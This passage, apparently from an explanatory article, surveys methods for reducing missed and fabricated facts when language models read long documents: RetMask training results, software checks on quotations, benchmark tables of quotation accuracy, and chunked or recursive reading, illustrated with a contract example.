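RetMask raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on HELMET's tasks at 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7 out of 100. Training against a copy with randomly chosen heads masked raised it only to 47.0, so most of the gain came from targeting the retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B, which started at 44.7, improved slightly less with RetMask (45.6) than with random heads (45.9). In relative terms, Llama improved most at citing sources (3.1 to 5.3, which is still very poor) and at ranking passages by relevance (13.7 to 18.2). Its summarising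 score rose by more points (27.8 to 33.5), but training with random heads masked raised it slightly further, to 34.1. Its score on artificial recall tests, already 95.1, hardly changed.

RetMask targets missed and half-recalled facts. The scores don't show whether it also reduces fabricated details, and the training doesn't reward the model for abstaining when recall still fails. RetMask mostly preserved the models' other abilities, with small losses in some cases, such as Llama's programming score. Ma and Okazaki didn't test models larger than 8 billion parameters.

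### Quotations that software can check

Another approach is to make the model quote its evidence and have ordinary software search the text for the quotation. In the contract example, this would catch the invented 60 days if the model also had to invent a clause to support it. The 30 days would pass because the breach clause is real, and "90 days' written notice" would also pass without the anniversary. If the model missed the notice clause, it would have nothing to quote, and the check could make it abstain instead of inventing an answer but couldn't supply the right one.

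Recent models rarely make up quotations. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered veterinary questions from up to ten articles and had to quote the source for every claim. A language model classified the quotations that did not exactly match the source, and it agreed with human labels 89% of the time.

| Model | Exact match | Match, ignoring formatting | Match or faithful paraphrase |
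|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 85.5% |

For the first three models, nearly every quotation that a strict check rejects is genuine. If Claude Opus 4.6 summarized the contract in thirty entries with one quotation each, the check would reject about three entries for differences in formatting or wording, and would catch a fabricated quotation in perhaps one summary out of ten. The check is more useful for Mistral Small 4, which fabricated about one quotation in seven.

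Many rejections of accurate quotations are avoidable. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, and 90.1% passed. Some of the rest failed because the database stored quotation marks in a different form, or because the model had quoted a part of the record that the check didn't search. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) standardises quotation marks, dashes and spaces before requiring an unbroken match of at least two words and eight characters. Its software drops any claim left without a valid quotation.

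A genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim it accompanies. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figures were 98.3% and 75.6% for GPT-5.4, and 56.5% and 24.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

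Opus mostly erred by quoting too little, and nearly all of its quotations supported at least part of the claim. A second search of the same guidelines for better quotations raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. A rule that deleted every claim not fully supported by its original quotation would have removed 63% of Opus's claims, even though at least three quarters of those had support elsewhere in the guidelines. Searching again before deleting claims takes more computation but removes far fewer supported ones.

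To catch real figures taken from the wrong passage, a system also has to check the quotation's meaning. *BatteryLake* (2026), which extracts data about batteries, requires the quotation to occur in the source and to imply the value. Otherwise, it records that the source doesn't state the value. The fact-checking system has a second model confirm that the quotations cover the whole claim. For numerical comparisons, if a quotation gives the period, the system's software also requires it to name the right year and no other. A similar rule for contracts could require the quoted clause to mention termination, which would reject the 30 days for remedying a breach. But it would also reject a valid clause that used the phrase "bringing this agreement to an end".

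Some systems go further and let the model return only passages copied from the source. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) call this approach hallucination-free. It prevents invented wording, but the model can still choose an irrelevant passage. In a test on 100 excerpts from research papers, 53 had nothing relevant to the query. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged broader selections, returned nothing for only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 of the irrelevant excerpts. A much smaller model trained for the task returned nothing for 60. Its selections were more precise but covered only 45% of the relevant words, compared with 73% for Mistral Small.

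### Reading a text in pieces

Long texts weaken recall, so a system can also split the contract into short pieces, ask the model the question about each piece, and combine the results. This should reduce missed facts, because each piece contains far less competing text. But most pieces don't contain the answer, so the model will often be asked about a fact that isn't in the text it was given.

Suppose software cuts the contract into 20 pieces of ten pages and accepts the first answer that isn't an abstention. The notice clause is in the tenth piece. If the model invents an answer for 5% of the pieces that lack one, the chance that it gets through the first nine without inventing anything is $0.95^9$, or 63%. If the contract has no notice clause at all, the chance of at least one invention in 20 pieces is 64%. With a fabrication rate of 1% per piece, that chance is still 18%. The breach clause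 on page 62 is a particular danger because the software reaches its piece before the right one.

*ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026) found that this simple rule worked at least as well as more elaborate ways of choosing among the answers, and attributes this to models abstaining on pieces without the answer. On two sets of questions that each needed one fact, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36.0% and 59.0% when reading in pieces, and 35.0% and 57.0% when given the whole document. Neither difference was statistically significant. The documents fitted easily in Haiku's window, and splitting them into pieces of up to 6,000 tokens used only 2% more input in total.

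Questions that needed several facts scored 34.6% when the documents were split into pieces, compared with 55.1% when they were not. The researchers had deliberately cut these short documents into 256-token pieces, which separated facts that belonged together, so the gap probably exaggerates the problem for ten-page pieces. But a contract still has definitions, schedules and amendments far from the clauses they affect. A model that is given only page 100 might correctly report the "90 days" stated there and miss the amendment on page 190.

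Near misses also remain a problem after the split. *Halo* (2026) gives the example of a question about earnings in 2022–23, where one piece of a report contains only the table for 2021–22. The model may take the earlier figure from that piece with high confidence, so choosing the most confident answer doesn't reliably help. Halo lets users state what a right answer should and shouldn't mention, such as "diluted" and not "basic" earnings per share. This could work well for a lawyer who knows which mistakes to expect with notice clauses, but less well for a manager who doesn't.

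A more flexible method lets the model choose what to read. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text outside the context and have the model write code to search it, split it and call itself on selected parts. The model can then follow a reference from one piece to another. With GPT-5, the method beat compaction by a median of 26% across the tests, and the coding agent Claude Code by 13%, at comparable cost. However, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that models can make redundant calls to themselves, with long delays, badly formatted answers and a very large increase in token use, and therefore in cost.
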